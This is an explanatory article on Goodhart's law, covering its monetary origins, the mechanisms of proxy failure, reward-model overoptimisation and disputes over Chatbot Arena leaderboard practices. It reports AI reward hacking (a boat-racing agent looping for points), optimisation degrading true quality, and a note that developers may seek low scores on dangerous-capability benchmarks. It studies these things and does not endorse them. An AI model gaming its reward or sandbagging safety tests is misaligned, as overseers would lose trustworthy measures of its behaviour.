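# Goodhart's law and metric gaming in AI evaluation and ethics measurement

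## What does Goodhart's law say, and what do AI metrics stand for?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people turn it into a target. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who made a similar remark about monetary policy in 1975. Others have since applied the idea to schools, hospitals, universities and artificial intelligence. AI developers rank their models by how many test questions they answer correctly. Banks and employers that use AI to sort applicants compute how often it favours one group over another. Safety teams count how often a model lies or helps with something dangerous. These numbers stand in for qualities that nobody can observe directly, and large sums of money depend on some of the scores.

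### The money supply after 1971

Goodhart worked at the Bank of England in the early 1970s, when many economists thought a central bank could steer the economy by steering the quantity of money. The regularity he had in mind was the demand-for-money function, which Goodhart (2007), in *Whatever became of the Monetary Aggregates?*, later wrote as

M / P = f(y, R, π) + w

Here M is the stock of money, P the price level, y real output, R the interest rate, π inflation and w an error term. The purchasing power people hold as cash and bank deposits depends on output, interest rates and inflation. If the function f is stable, a central bank can treat an unexpected jump in M as information about spending, and can work out how far to raise R to bring M down. In 1970 Goodhart and his colleague Andrew Crockett tested the relationship between money, output and prices. According to Hartmann, Huang and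 Schoenmaker (2018), in *The Changing Fortunes of Central Banking*, the first results pointed to a fairly stable relationship.

Until 1971, the authorities capped bank lending, and a cartel of the big banks fixed the rates on deposits and loans. A new regime, Competition and Credit Control, then abolished both the caps and the cartel. Banks began to compete by paying more for deposits while keeping loans cheap. At times in 1972 and 1973, deposit rates exceeded loan rates, so a company could borrow from one bank, deposit the money in another and keep the difference. This practice, which bankers called the merry-go-round, added to the official count of money although nobody had bought anything. Over one half-year in 1973, broad money (M3, roughly cash plus all bank deposits) grew at an annual rate of almost 30%, about £1 billion more than forecast.

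The old equations had worked because the cartel kept the gap between the two rates constant. Nobody estimating the equations could have seen that the gap mattered, because it had never changed. Goodhart (1984) called the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy" in his paper about the episode, *Problems of Monetary Management*.

Goodhart first gave that paper in Sydney in 1975. The law comes from its sentence saying that a regularity of this sort "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Radix UK's *Big data* includes his later remark to an interviewer that he is better known for "a throwaway line in a speech" than for hundreds of more serious articles.

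Goodhart's law is narrower than it sounds. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that it concerns regularities that are real but depend on the institutions of their time. For example, sales of wedding rings in April predict weddings in June and births a year or so later. But a government that rationed rings to reduce births would find that couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying.

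Nobody in the British story cheated, although the way people use the phrase now can suggest otherwise. The companies on the merry-go-round wanted a profit and did not care what happened to M3. M3 failed as a measure of money, but for the next few years M1, a narrower count to which the authorities gave less weight, stayed close to the path that earlier research had predicted.

Many other measures followed M3. In *The Objectives for, and Conduct of, Monetary Policy in the 1990s*, Goodhart (1992) recalled that studies of the demand for money "multiplied like rabbits" in the era of money targets, and that a remarkable number of the equations looked sound but soon failed. McIntyre (2000), a Cambridge applied mathematician, gives the usual reason, which is that financial institutions can easily invent new kinds of asset that the authorities' chosen measure doesn't count.

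Goodhart did not believe that a measure becomes useless when it fails as a target. By 2007 most central banks had stopped giving the money figures much attention, and he argued that this had gone too far, because the growth of money and bank lending still carried information about credit that the fashionable models left out. He also thought he had been credited "without much justification" with undermining monetarism.

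### How the sentence changed

Few people who cite the law today quote Goodhart. The version usually quoted today came two decades later, from writing about accountability. In a 1996 book chapter, Keith Hoskin rendered the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern took it up from Hoskin in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article on the inspection of British universities, where she wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper second, a good but common class of British degree. The more people expect every student to get one, the less they can learn from it about any particular student.

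Goodhart was talking about a relationship between two quantities that a government tried to exploit, whereas Strathern's sentence covers any measure and any target. It also drops the words "tend to", though Goodhart did not always include them himself. In the wording that Hartmann and colleagues quote from his 1984 book, the regularity simply collapses. Steele suspects that Goodhart overstated the point for effect.

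The law's meaning has continued to drift. *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in FORRT's glossary for researchers, presents it as the observation that measuring something "inherently changes user behaviour", and McIntyre compares it to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. On both readings, measurement does damage even when nobody sets a target. This is a much stronger claim, and Goodhart never made it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) remark in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that people have stretched the term, perhaps to the point of ambiguity, so they split it into four mechanisms.

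At about the same time as Goodhart, the economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships estimated under one policy cannot be used to predict the results of another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. The one real difference Steele sees is that Lucas thought an economist who models how rational people will respond to the new policy may find a relationship that still holds under it.

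Campbell's law is more closely related, and probably older. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who wrote about research methods, held that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor. He gave the example of school achievement tests, which can be a fair guide to what pupils know while teachers aim at general competence. Once the scores become the goal of teaching, the tests lose that value and the teaching gets worse. The famous sentence in *'Improving ratings'* leaves out the harm to the process itself, but Strathern warns elsewhere in the article that audit "jeopardizes the life it audits". Versions of Campbell's formulation go back to 1969, six years before Goodhart's Sydney paper, and Manheim and Garrabrant accept that Campbell arguably has the better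 claim to priority, although Goodhart's name stuck.

### What can go wrong with an exam

Campbell and Strathern both used examinations as an example, and nearly everyone has taken one, so exams are useful for defining some terms. Suppose a country wants to know how well its sixteen-year-olds understand chemistry. That understanding is the *construct*, the quality one wants to know about. To measure it, the country sets a two-hour exam and records each pupil's mark. The mark is a *metric*, a number that people compute from observations and use to make decisions. It is also a *proxy*, because it stands in for a construct that nobody can observe directly.

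If universities select on the mark, newspapers rank schools by it, and head teachers' jobs depend on the ranking, everyone involved starts to look for ways to raise the mark. How hard they look is the *optimisation pressure* on it. Some of the ways they find improve chemistry teaching, but they may also coach pupils to produce the phrases that examiners reward, or steer weak candidates into another subject before the entry deadline. *Gaming* is raising a metric in ways that do not improve the construct, and it need not break any rule.

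People who complain that exam results mean nothing may have different faults in mind. The exam may have been poor from the start. If it asked only for definitions and formulas, a high mark never showed much understanding, even before anyone had a reason to care about the mark. People often wrongly blame Goodhart's law for this sort of failure.

Or the exam may have been a good measure at first and become a worse one over the years. Teachers learn which topics come up, spend their time on those and neglect the rest. Their pupils do know the tested topics better, but the examiners chose those topics as a sample of the whole subject, and we can no longer infer much from the mark about how well pupils know the rest of it.

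A school games the metric if it quietly drops its weak exam candidates. Its average score rises, but its pupils know no more chemistry than before.

In practice, decay and gaming are often hard to separate, and gaming is a common cause of decay. But a metric can decay without anyone gaming it, as M3 did when the cartel ended, and as a degree class does when most students reach it by honest work. Showing each problem takes different evidence. To show that a metric was poor from the start, a critic has to compare it with the construct before the pressure began. To show decay, the critic needs that comparison and a later one. To show gaming, the critic needs evidence of what somebody did, and a weakening correlation is not enough.

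People who read a metric can make a different kind of mistake, which is to take the metric for the construct it stands for. Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and Bill Tayler, who study management accounting, named this habit *surrogation*. For example, a manager responsible for customer satisfaction may come to believe that the survey score is customer satisfaction. The three researchers found that paying managers by the measure made the habit worse, that it persisted without the payment, and that paying on several measures weakened the effect of the incentive. Tayler, Paul Black and others later found that just showing managers a measure can be enough to cause it. Someone who surrogates has lost sight of the difference between the metric and the construct, unlike someone who games an exam, and so has no reason to check whether the metric still reflects the construct.

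### Scores for machines

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. A coding benchmark might test how many of several hundred faulty programs a model can repair. The construct is coding ability, or roughly whether the model could help a programmer with a problem outside the set. Developers publish these scores when they announce new models, and websites compile them into public rankings, or *leaderboards*. Customers consult the rankings to choose a supplier, and investors who can't test the models themselves consult them too. Developers also use benchmarks of dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, to help decide whether to release a model. They may be tempted to seek low scores on those benchmarks.

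A *fairness metric* compares how a system treats different groups of people. One metric might show whether a lender's software approves men and women at the same rate, and another, with a different formula, whether it makes mistakes equally often about both. The construct is fair treatment, and people disagreed about what that requires long before there were computers. Lenders, employers and public agencies compute these metrics, as do the firms that sell them software and the auditors who examine it. Many of the consequences are legal. Discrimination law can apply to a decision whether or not software helped make it, so a company has good reason to want figures it can show to a regulator or a court.

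Measures of ethical behaviour are looser. An *ethics score* may be the share of harmful requests a model refuses, the rate at which it gives honest answers under pressure to mislead, or how often its verdicts on moral dilemmas match those of a human panel. The construct behind all of these is something like a reliable disposition to act well, including in situations no tester thought of. Testers can check a repaired program by running it, but they have no comparable way to check a verdict on a dilemma. Developers include ethics scores in the safety documents they publish with a model and consider them when deciding whether to release it. The scores are also about the easiest assurance to give corporate and government buyers, who may ask for them when they want evidence that a system is responsible.

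AI can put more pressure on a metric than schools can, because teachers and pupils have limited time and get tired. Developers *train* a model with an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside it, often billions of them, in whatever direction improves a score. If that score is also the metric, or close to it, the search for ways to raise it is automatic and extremely thorough. The result can look just like gaming even when no one intended it.

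Those billions of numbers are also the main reason people call such a model a *black box*. People can see its inputs and outputs, but they cannot read off or check the reasons for an output. Secrecy can have the same effect. If a bank hides a simple scoring formula, the formula is a black box to the applicants it rejects, but not to the bank. With a large neural network, even the developer's own engineers largely cannot see the reasons for an output. An examiner who suspects that a pupil has memorised an answer can ask to see the working. A model can print working too, but that working may not match the process that produced the answer. Researchers have traced parts of that process in some models, but not enough to replace test scores.

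## Why does optimising a proxy make it a worse measure?

Britain's money figures became unreliable for reasons specific to British banking, but Manheim and Garrabrant think the many failures attributed to Goodhart's law share a few mechanisms. They use the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They describe four ways this can happen, which real cases often combine: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

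### Luck

Regressional Goodhart is the simplest of the four. Picking the candidate with the highest score selects for quality and for whatever else raised the score. A developer might privately test 27 versions of a model, as companies have done on the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, and publish only the best result. The winning version is probably better than average, but luck probably raised its score too.

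We can calculate how lucky the winner is in a simple case. Let each version's score be M = G + ε, where G is its true quality and ε is noise. Suppose G and ε are independent and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. Variances of independent quantities add, so M has variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.00 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's average score on M is about 2.83.

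To find out how much of that is quality, one needs the expected G at a given M. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula:

E[G | M = m] = E[G] + (m − E[G] − E[ε]) × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ε))

The winner's lead comes from quality and luck in proportion to their variances. Here the variances are equal, so half of the lead is luck and the winner's true quality averages about 1.41. Its score on a second test with fresh noise would also average about 1.41. A more precise test narrows the gap between score and quality. If the noise had a quarter of the variance, the winner would score about 2.23 and its quality would average about 1.79.

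If all 27 versions are equally good, G does not vary, so the fraction in the formula is zero. The best version still scores about 2.00, but its whole lead is luck. Someone who sees only the winning score cannot tell which situation produced it.

When the versions do differ, selecting on M is still a good idea. A version picked at random has an average quality of 0, and a developer who could see G directly would get 2.00. Adding more candidates increases both the exaggeration and the quality: the best of 1,000 scores about 4.58 and has an average quality of about 2.29. Manheim and Garrabrant are right that the regressional effect "cannot be avoided" with an inexact metric, but this form of the problem is mild.

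The score is less reliable for ranking the top candidates than for ranking the whole field. The correlation between M and G is about 0.71 over all candidates but only about 0.30 among the top 1% by score, because those candidates' scores hardly differ while their quality still does. A leaderboard can therefore separate strong models from weak ones but be of little use for choosing among the top five.

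### When the relationship itself changes

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selecting for high scores leads into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. The proxy may have been a simplification that fitted ordinary cases well enough, as a straight line fits a short stretch of a curve, or the world may work differently at the extreme. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges, which may read too low in winds stronger than they were designed to measure.

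Developers often train chatbots against a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. When Gao and colleagues optimised against such models, the answers first improved and then got worse, while the reward model's score kept rising.

Human judgements are expensive, so the experiment used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human judges. The researchers treated its scores as the truth and trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. They then optimised a chatbot against the imitations. One method was *best-of-n* sampling, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest score. For this method the true score followed

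R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the optimisation has moved the answers from where they started. The researchers estimated α, the initial rate of improvement, and β, which sets how quickly the imitation's errors reduce that rate. The true score peaks at d = α/2β, and by d = α/β the whole gain is lost. They settled on this formula after tests with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The true score peaked higher with larger imitations trained on more data.

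The bell-curve noise of the 27 versions cannot produce such a fall, because the expected G in that case always rises with M. Something else has to be going on, either errors of a nastier kind or another of the four mechanisms. (The large model was itself only a stand-in for people, so the experiment shows how one model's approval parts company with another's.)

In causal Goodhart, the person using the metric intervenes in the world in a way that changes the metric's relationship to the goal. A planner may use an excellent model of wind speeds to place windmills, but enough windmills will slow the wind and make the model inaccurate. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, simulated a recommender system whose suggestions gradually change what its user likes, and scored 100,000 settings of it with a measure that underestimated this change.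 The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction, but the setting with the highest measured score had a true satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for another setting.

Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with goals of their own. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) describes how French officials in Hanoi, fearing the plague, paid a bounty for each rat's tail in 1902. Residents brought in thousands of tails. Soon people noticed live rats without tails, perhaps left to breed, and some residents had begun farming rats. When the officials ended the scheme, the farmers released their rats. Similarly, loan applicants might learn that a lender's AI gives higher scores for a detail they can easily change. Changing it would raise their scores without improving their ability to repay.

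The British episode of 1973 belongs to more than one of these categories. The end of the cartel makes it a causal failure, and the companies on the merry-go-round also make it an adversarial one. Manheim and Garrabrant concede that their categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed.

### The largest errors

Whether optimisation leads to mild exaggeration or disaster depends largely on the size of the biggest errors. Statisticians describe this by the *tail* of a distribution. Human height has a light tail, since nobody is five times as tall as the average, while wealth has a heavy one. Two people with a remarkable combined height are probably both tall, but if two people own ten billion dollars between them, one of them probably owns nearly all of it.

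A candidate's score is the sum of its quality and some error. If errors have a heavier tail than quality, strong selection mostly picks candidates with enormous errors and unremarkable quality. Strong selection does pick outstanding candidates when quality has the heavier tail.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) sorts outcomes by what happens to G as selection on M becomes ever stricter. In the *benign* case, as with the 27 versions, M becomes a steadily worse measure of differences among the top candidates, but G keeps rising to its maximum, so optimisation stays useful. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that this also holds when normally distributed errors are correlated with quality, as long as quality varies more than error does.

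In the *weak* case, G stops short of its maximum and further optimisation is useless. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give an example where quality lies between 0 and 1 and the errors follow an exponential distribution. Above a certain score, the correlation between M and G is exactly zero and average quality stops rising. If the errors are small, it levels off close to 1. Errors with heavier tails can eliminate the gain altogether. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the selected candidates falls back to that of the whole population. They call this outcome catastrophic, although it is no worse than not optimising.

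In the *strong* case, optimisation does harm, and G falls towards its minimum. (El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "strong" more broadly, for any case in which M and G become negatively correlated at the top.) For this to happen, the size of the error has to depend on quality, with the largest errors where quality is worst. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which average quality falls without limit, even though the errors average zero and have the same small variance at every level of quality. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes a case that shows how optimisation can do harm. An AI trained to score points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to go round in circles collecting them, which kept it from ever finishing the race.

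Maier and colleagues treat tail thickness as the main factor that decides between the three cases. One of Majka and El-Mhamdi's results does not fit easily with this view. For heavy-tailed errors that tend to be larger when quality is low, they find that quality falls faster if the tail is somewhat lighter, so the link between error and quality can matter as much as the tail.

A metric's correlation with quality is a poor guide to how hard one can safely optimise the metric, because the limit also depends on how the metric's errors are distributed, which the correlation doesn't reveal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer rough rules for errors that are independent of quality. If the errors follow a power law, which has a heavy tail, a metric with a correlation of 0.99 is safe only for picking the top 14% of candidates, and picking the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors are normal,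 their rule implies that a correlation of 0.99 is enough to pick one candidate in about 50 billion.

There is little evidence about whether real metrics have light-tailed or heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues had two reward models score tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a chatbot. The scores mostly looked bell-shaped, though one test was ambiguous, and a search for texts with extremely high scores found none, which suggests light-tailed errors. Maier and colleagues nonetheless consider the strong case a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because a score omits much of what people want and the error can grow in any of those directions. They give no measurements of tails, and Kwa and colleagues' results suggest otherwise for the two models tested.

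But those two models were small, and light-tailed errors alone do not make optimisation safe. Quality should keep rising under optimisation if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, but it fell in Gao and colleagues' experiment. The most likely explanation is that the errors there were not independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues themselves think that independence probably fails in practice.

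### Work that nobody measures

A metric can do harm even if it has no noise and nobody cheats. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought this would make teachers work harder, but critics preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

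The two economists model a teacher who divides effort between basic skills, which a test measures, and higher-order thinking, which nobody can measure. The school pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each point on the test. The size of the best bonus depends on the expression

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ is the value to the school of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on thinking skills. C₂₂ is how quickly teaching thinking skills gets harder as the teacher does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much harder it gets when the teacher puts more effort into basic skills. If C₁₂ is positive, the two tasks compete for the teacher's energy, and the best bonus is smaller. It can be zero even when basic skills are valuable and the test measures them perfectly. If C₁₂ is negative, work on one task makes the other easier, and the school should pay a larger bonus.

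Their most extreme example is a builder who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not courtesy, care or good advice. Suppose the job is worthless without these, and the builder cares only about the total amount of effort. Any bonus for punctuality then leads the builder to put all their effort into finishing on time, so the best contract is a flat fee. This assumes that people will do a fair amount of work without a bonus, which seems true of most builders and teachers.

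Holmstrom and Milgrom think this helps explain why so few employment contracts include strong incentives. They cite studies which found that electronic component firms tended to employ their own salespeople, instead of using independent agents, where they had trouble measuring each person's sales. In fast-food chains, franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales revenue, while managers of very similar company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit incentive. These patterns fit the theory, though other theories might explain them too.

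The multitask argument concerns work that the metric leaves out, so a better test of basic skills doesn't answer it. It applies readily to AI developers, who have limited engineers and computing budgets and can direct them towards the abilities that popular benchmarks measure. It also applies to a lender that equalises one fairness metric and neglects whatever that metric leaves out. But the damage depends on whether effort on measured work comes at the expense of unmeasured work. If practice on benchmark problems also makes a model better at ordinary programming, chasing the benchmark may benefit the developer's customers.

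### People who know the formula

Goodhart returned to the subject in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), which describes a hypothetical statistician who uses honest data about past borrowers to build a rule for predicting how future ones will turn out. The rule multiplies each fact about an applicant by a weight and adds up the results. Once the statistician publishes the rule, applicants can alter the facts they report, at a cost.

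In the simplest version, shifting a fact by an amount a takes an applicant ca²/2 in effort, where c reflects how hard the fact is to alter, so each further bit of exaggeration takes more effort than the last. If the fact has weight β in the score, the applicant's best shift is β/c, which raises the score by β²/c. Doubling the weight therefore doubles the tampering and quadruples the resulting error in the score. People tamper most with the facts that carry the most weight and are easiest to alter.

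With a weight of 2 and a cost c of 1, every applicant shifts the fact by 2, at a cost of 2, and gains 4 points. Since everyone gains the same 4 points, a statistician who knows the costs can subtract 4 from every score and predict as accurately as before. Applicants still exaggerate, because anyone who refuses saves a cost of 2 but loses 4 points. As a result, they all incur the cost without gaining an advantage.

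If large values are easier to inflate than small ones, as may be true of company accounts, subtracting a constant no longer works. The statistician has to lower the weights instead, and for some combinations of weights and costs the equation for the right weight has no solution. Hennessy and Goodhart's method also assumes that everyone faces the same known costs. They cite work by the economists Frankel and Kartik in which applicants' costs differ and no correction removes the error. A high score may then come from a good borrower or someone who finds exaggeration easy.

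Still, this is an exception to Goodhart's law, even though it carries Goodhart's name. The metric is public and everybody games it, but it remains as predictive as before.

### Does the law predict anything?

Some measures become targets and remain good measures, as the corrected lending rule does, so Strathern's sentence is false if taken literally. Even *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that proxies need not become harmful and that stronger optimisation does not always make results worse.

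The safest metrics are those that can't be improved without improving the construct. A sprinter can hardly lower a 100-metre time without running faster, and the time is very nearly what we want to know. Few proxies are this close to their constructs. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* gives some practical reasons, including the limited time and money people have to compute a proxy. Scientific journal editors want to know whether a study's result will replicate, but they have to decide whether to publish before anyone can know.

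An imperfect metric can also remain useful if it is optimised weakly enough. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) presents a theorem called Goldilocks' law. According to the theorem, an AI agent that maximises an imperfect proxy can improve on the present situation if its designers limit its capabilities enough. A sufficiently capable agent with the same proxy brings about a catastrophe, unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. The theorem shows that a safe level of capability exists but does not identify it.

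John and colleagues reformulate the law to allow for such exceptions. They argue that optimising an imperfect proxy creates pressure that pushes it away from the goal, and that the two diverge when nothing in the system counterbalances that pressure. The divergence is often only partial, and nobody has to intend it. This version is more accurate than the slogan but harder to refute, because someone could attribute any metric's failure to excessive pressure and its success to an unidentified counterweight. Unless someone names the counterweight in advance, no observation could count against the claim.

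The individual mechanisms behind Goodhart's law make testable predictions, though a critic could fairly conclude that the law in general predicts very little. If the lead of the best of 27 versions is half luck, that lead should shrink by about half on a fresh test. If it doesn't shrink, noise was not the problem. Hennessy and Goodhart's model implies that applicants will tamper most with heavily weighted facts that are easy to alter, and a lender can check this prediction against its records. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model implies that a bonus for one task will make people do worse on competing tasks that nobody measures, so a researcher has to examine those tasks to test it.

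There is less agreement on whether anyone can predict the point at which further optimisation starts to do harm. Maier and colleagues argue that this is impossible for general-purpose AI, because nobody can write down the true goal and so nobody can know how the errors behave. Yet Gao and colleagues' formula did predict the true score well beyond the data they had fitted it to, because they had chosen the model that defined the truth and could consult it whenever they liked. A developer that trains a chatbot to please people has to ask people instead, which is slow and expensive but can show whether quality has begun to fall. Maier and colleagues' position is more convincing for goals that people cannot judge reliably. They recommend stopping the optimisation early, with a safety margin, but do not say how large the margin should be, which nobody could know if they are right that the point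 where harm begins is unpredictable.

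## How do developers climb a leaderboard without a better model?

Asking people is the obvious way to check a chatbot that has learned to please a reward model, and Chatbot Arena does this on a large scale. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley opened the site, now called Arena, in 2023. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Arena turns the votes into a public ranking. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by Arena's scores.

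Besides building a better model, a developer can rise in this ranking by testing many versions and publishing the one with the luckiest score, training on the questions that voters tend to ask, entering a version that customers will never get, or learning which style of answer wins votes.

### From votes to ratings

A simple count of wins would favour models that met weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also apply to sport. It gives each competitor i a positive strength πᵢ, and the chance that i beats j is

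P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A program then looks for the strengths that best fit the votes. Suppose A beats B two times in three, and B beats C equally often. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit both results and imply that A would beat C four times in five, even if voters never compare the two. Arena publishes the strengths on a scale like chess ratings. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time, and a 10-point lead only about 51%.

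The prediction about A and C depends on three assumptions. Visitors have to keep asking roughly the same mix of questions, because the strength of a model that writes good essays but bad code depends on that mix. A chain of battles has to connect every pair of models. And the results counted for each model have to be a fair sample of its performance, with nobody choosing which ones to keep.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that Arena's practices undermined all of these assumptions. It combines several sources covering 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers, between January 2024 and April 2025. Eight of the thirteen authors worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began investigating Arena after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few battles. Arena also has its own interests, because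 it depends on developers to supply the models.

### The best of 27

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels, and they don't have to publish the results. Singh and colleagues collected battles between January and March 2025 and identified 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, 10 from Google, and none from universities. Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for questions about images.

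*Selective disclosure* means running several tests and publishing only the favourable results. Part of the winner's lead is luck, as in the earlier calculation for the best of 27 versions. To measure this luck on the real site, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

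Arena replied to the study that the margins of error on the identical copies overlap, so their scores differ by no more than one would expect from chance. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who can keep the higher of two scores benefits from chance differences. Each score had a margin of about 20 points either way. If these are the usual 95% margins, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

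Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect, but the simulation is weaker evidence. In their summary, they report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, but in their detailed account they report about 50 points from testing 20. Arena objected that they had chosen how much the simulated versions varied in quality, and that this choice determines the size of the gain. Arena estimates that picking the best of 50 tests adds about 11 points when there are 3,000 votes. A model with an 11-point lead wins 51.6% of its matches against the lower-rated model, compared with 50% if they were tied.

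That estimate covers only luck. If the 27 versions differ, the developer also finds the one voters like best, and Arena regards this as a service: "A good benchmark should help people find the best model." This is reasonable as long as voters like what customers need, but it gives an advantage to developers who test more. Singh and colleagues simulated two families of models and found that the weaker family could rank higher if its developer picked the best of several versions while the other developer entered only one.

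The two sides also disagree about who knew that providers could test many versions privately. Singh and colleagues call this an unstated policy for preferred providers. Arena replied that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many versions as the site had room for. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two or three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But in the same reply it promised that future rules would "explicitly state" that every provider may test several versions. The old rules apparently did not say so explicitly, so a small laboratory could easily have missed the opportunity.

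### The questions voters ask

Developers get data from Arena as well as a score. When a model runs on its developer's own servers, the developer sees every question that visitors ask it. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all the data from the site and OpenAI 20.4%. The 83 *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, together received 29.7%. Developers get more data when they enter more versions and when their models appear in more battles. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in as many as 34% of a day's battles, while no model from the small company Reka ever exceeded 3.3%.

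Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience. It also rejected a claim that open models account for only 8.8% of the leaderboard, and put the figure at 40.9%. Most of the gap arises because the lower figure counts only fully open-source models. Singh and colleagues' published estimate rises to 38.6% when open-weight models are included.

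Old questions help a developer prepare for new ones because some recur. About 7% of the questions from December 2024 came up again word for word in January 2025. To estimate how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples taken from Arena. OpenAI's GPT-4o then judged each version's answers against those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's visitors. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons. The version with 30% Arena data won 42.7%, and the one with 70% won 49.9%.

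Arena objected that the experiment does not show that anyone can gain as much on Arena itself, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions with an AI judge and no human votes. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings, but a correlation among models that were not trained for the test may not hold for one that was. The experiment makes it likely that training on Arena data improves a model's Arena score, but it does not show how many points a real competitor would gain.

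It is also unclear whether this would be gaming. Training on questions from real users probably makes a model more useful to them. Singh and colleagues argue that the improvement was specific to Arena, because scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, did not improve (66.5% with no Arena data, 64.4% with some and 65.9% with the most). But practice at answering chat questions would teach a model little about law or anatomy. Arena's visitors are an unusual group. A large share are software developers, and one sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions that mentioned *Star Trek* but none that mentioned Chaucer. Testing the three models on open-ended questions from people who don't use Arena would have been more informative.

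### Models that disappear

Arena also retires older models. Its public code listed 47 as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, without any announcement. Arena had retired 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones, a smaller imbalance than in the division of the data.

Retiring a model can distort the ranking if visitors' questions change. On Arena, the share of questions in Russian grew from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model with excellent Russian that left the site in 2023 would keep a rating from a time when few questions were in Russian. Singh and colleagues simulated battles between four models on two kinds of task. Model B beat model D in 90% of battles on the first task but only 20% on the second, and the battles gradually shifted towards the second. The models finished in a different order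 when D retired halfway through than when it stayed. Because the win rates were invented, the simulation shows that the problem can occur but doesn't measure how much it has affected Arena.

### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations:

- Publish every score, including those of private versions.
- Set a public limit on private versions, for example three at a time per provider.
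- Retire proprietary and open models at equal rates.
- Choose battles that reduce uncertainty about the ranking, without favouring large providers.
- List every model that leaves the leaderboard.

Arena has adopted the last of these and now keeps a public list of retired models. It has not adopted the first two. Its current rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allow several private versions with no fixed limit, and Arena still gives developers the results in private.

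It has, however, reduced the advantage of selective disclosure. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 the scores of models that were tested anonymously have been labeled "preliminary" until the models receive enough votes after release. These new votes are unaffected by the luck that helped a model get selected, but how much of that luck remains in the score depends on how Arena treats the old votes. If Arena pooled 3,000 votes from before the release with 2,000 from after it, about three-fifths of the exaggeration would remain. An initial exaggeration of 11 points would shrink to about 7, which is small but is not the rapid disappearance that Arena described in its reply.

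Since July 2025, Arena has also given each battle less weight if the models in it appear often. This keeps those models from dominating the calculation, but it doesn't give the others any more data. As recently as April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) explicitly allowed extra battles for new and leading models. The current rules mention only unspecified "adjustments" to otherwise equal treatment.

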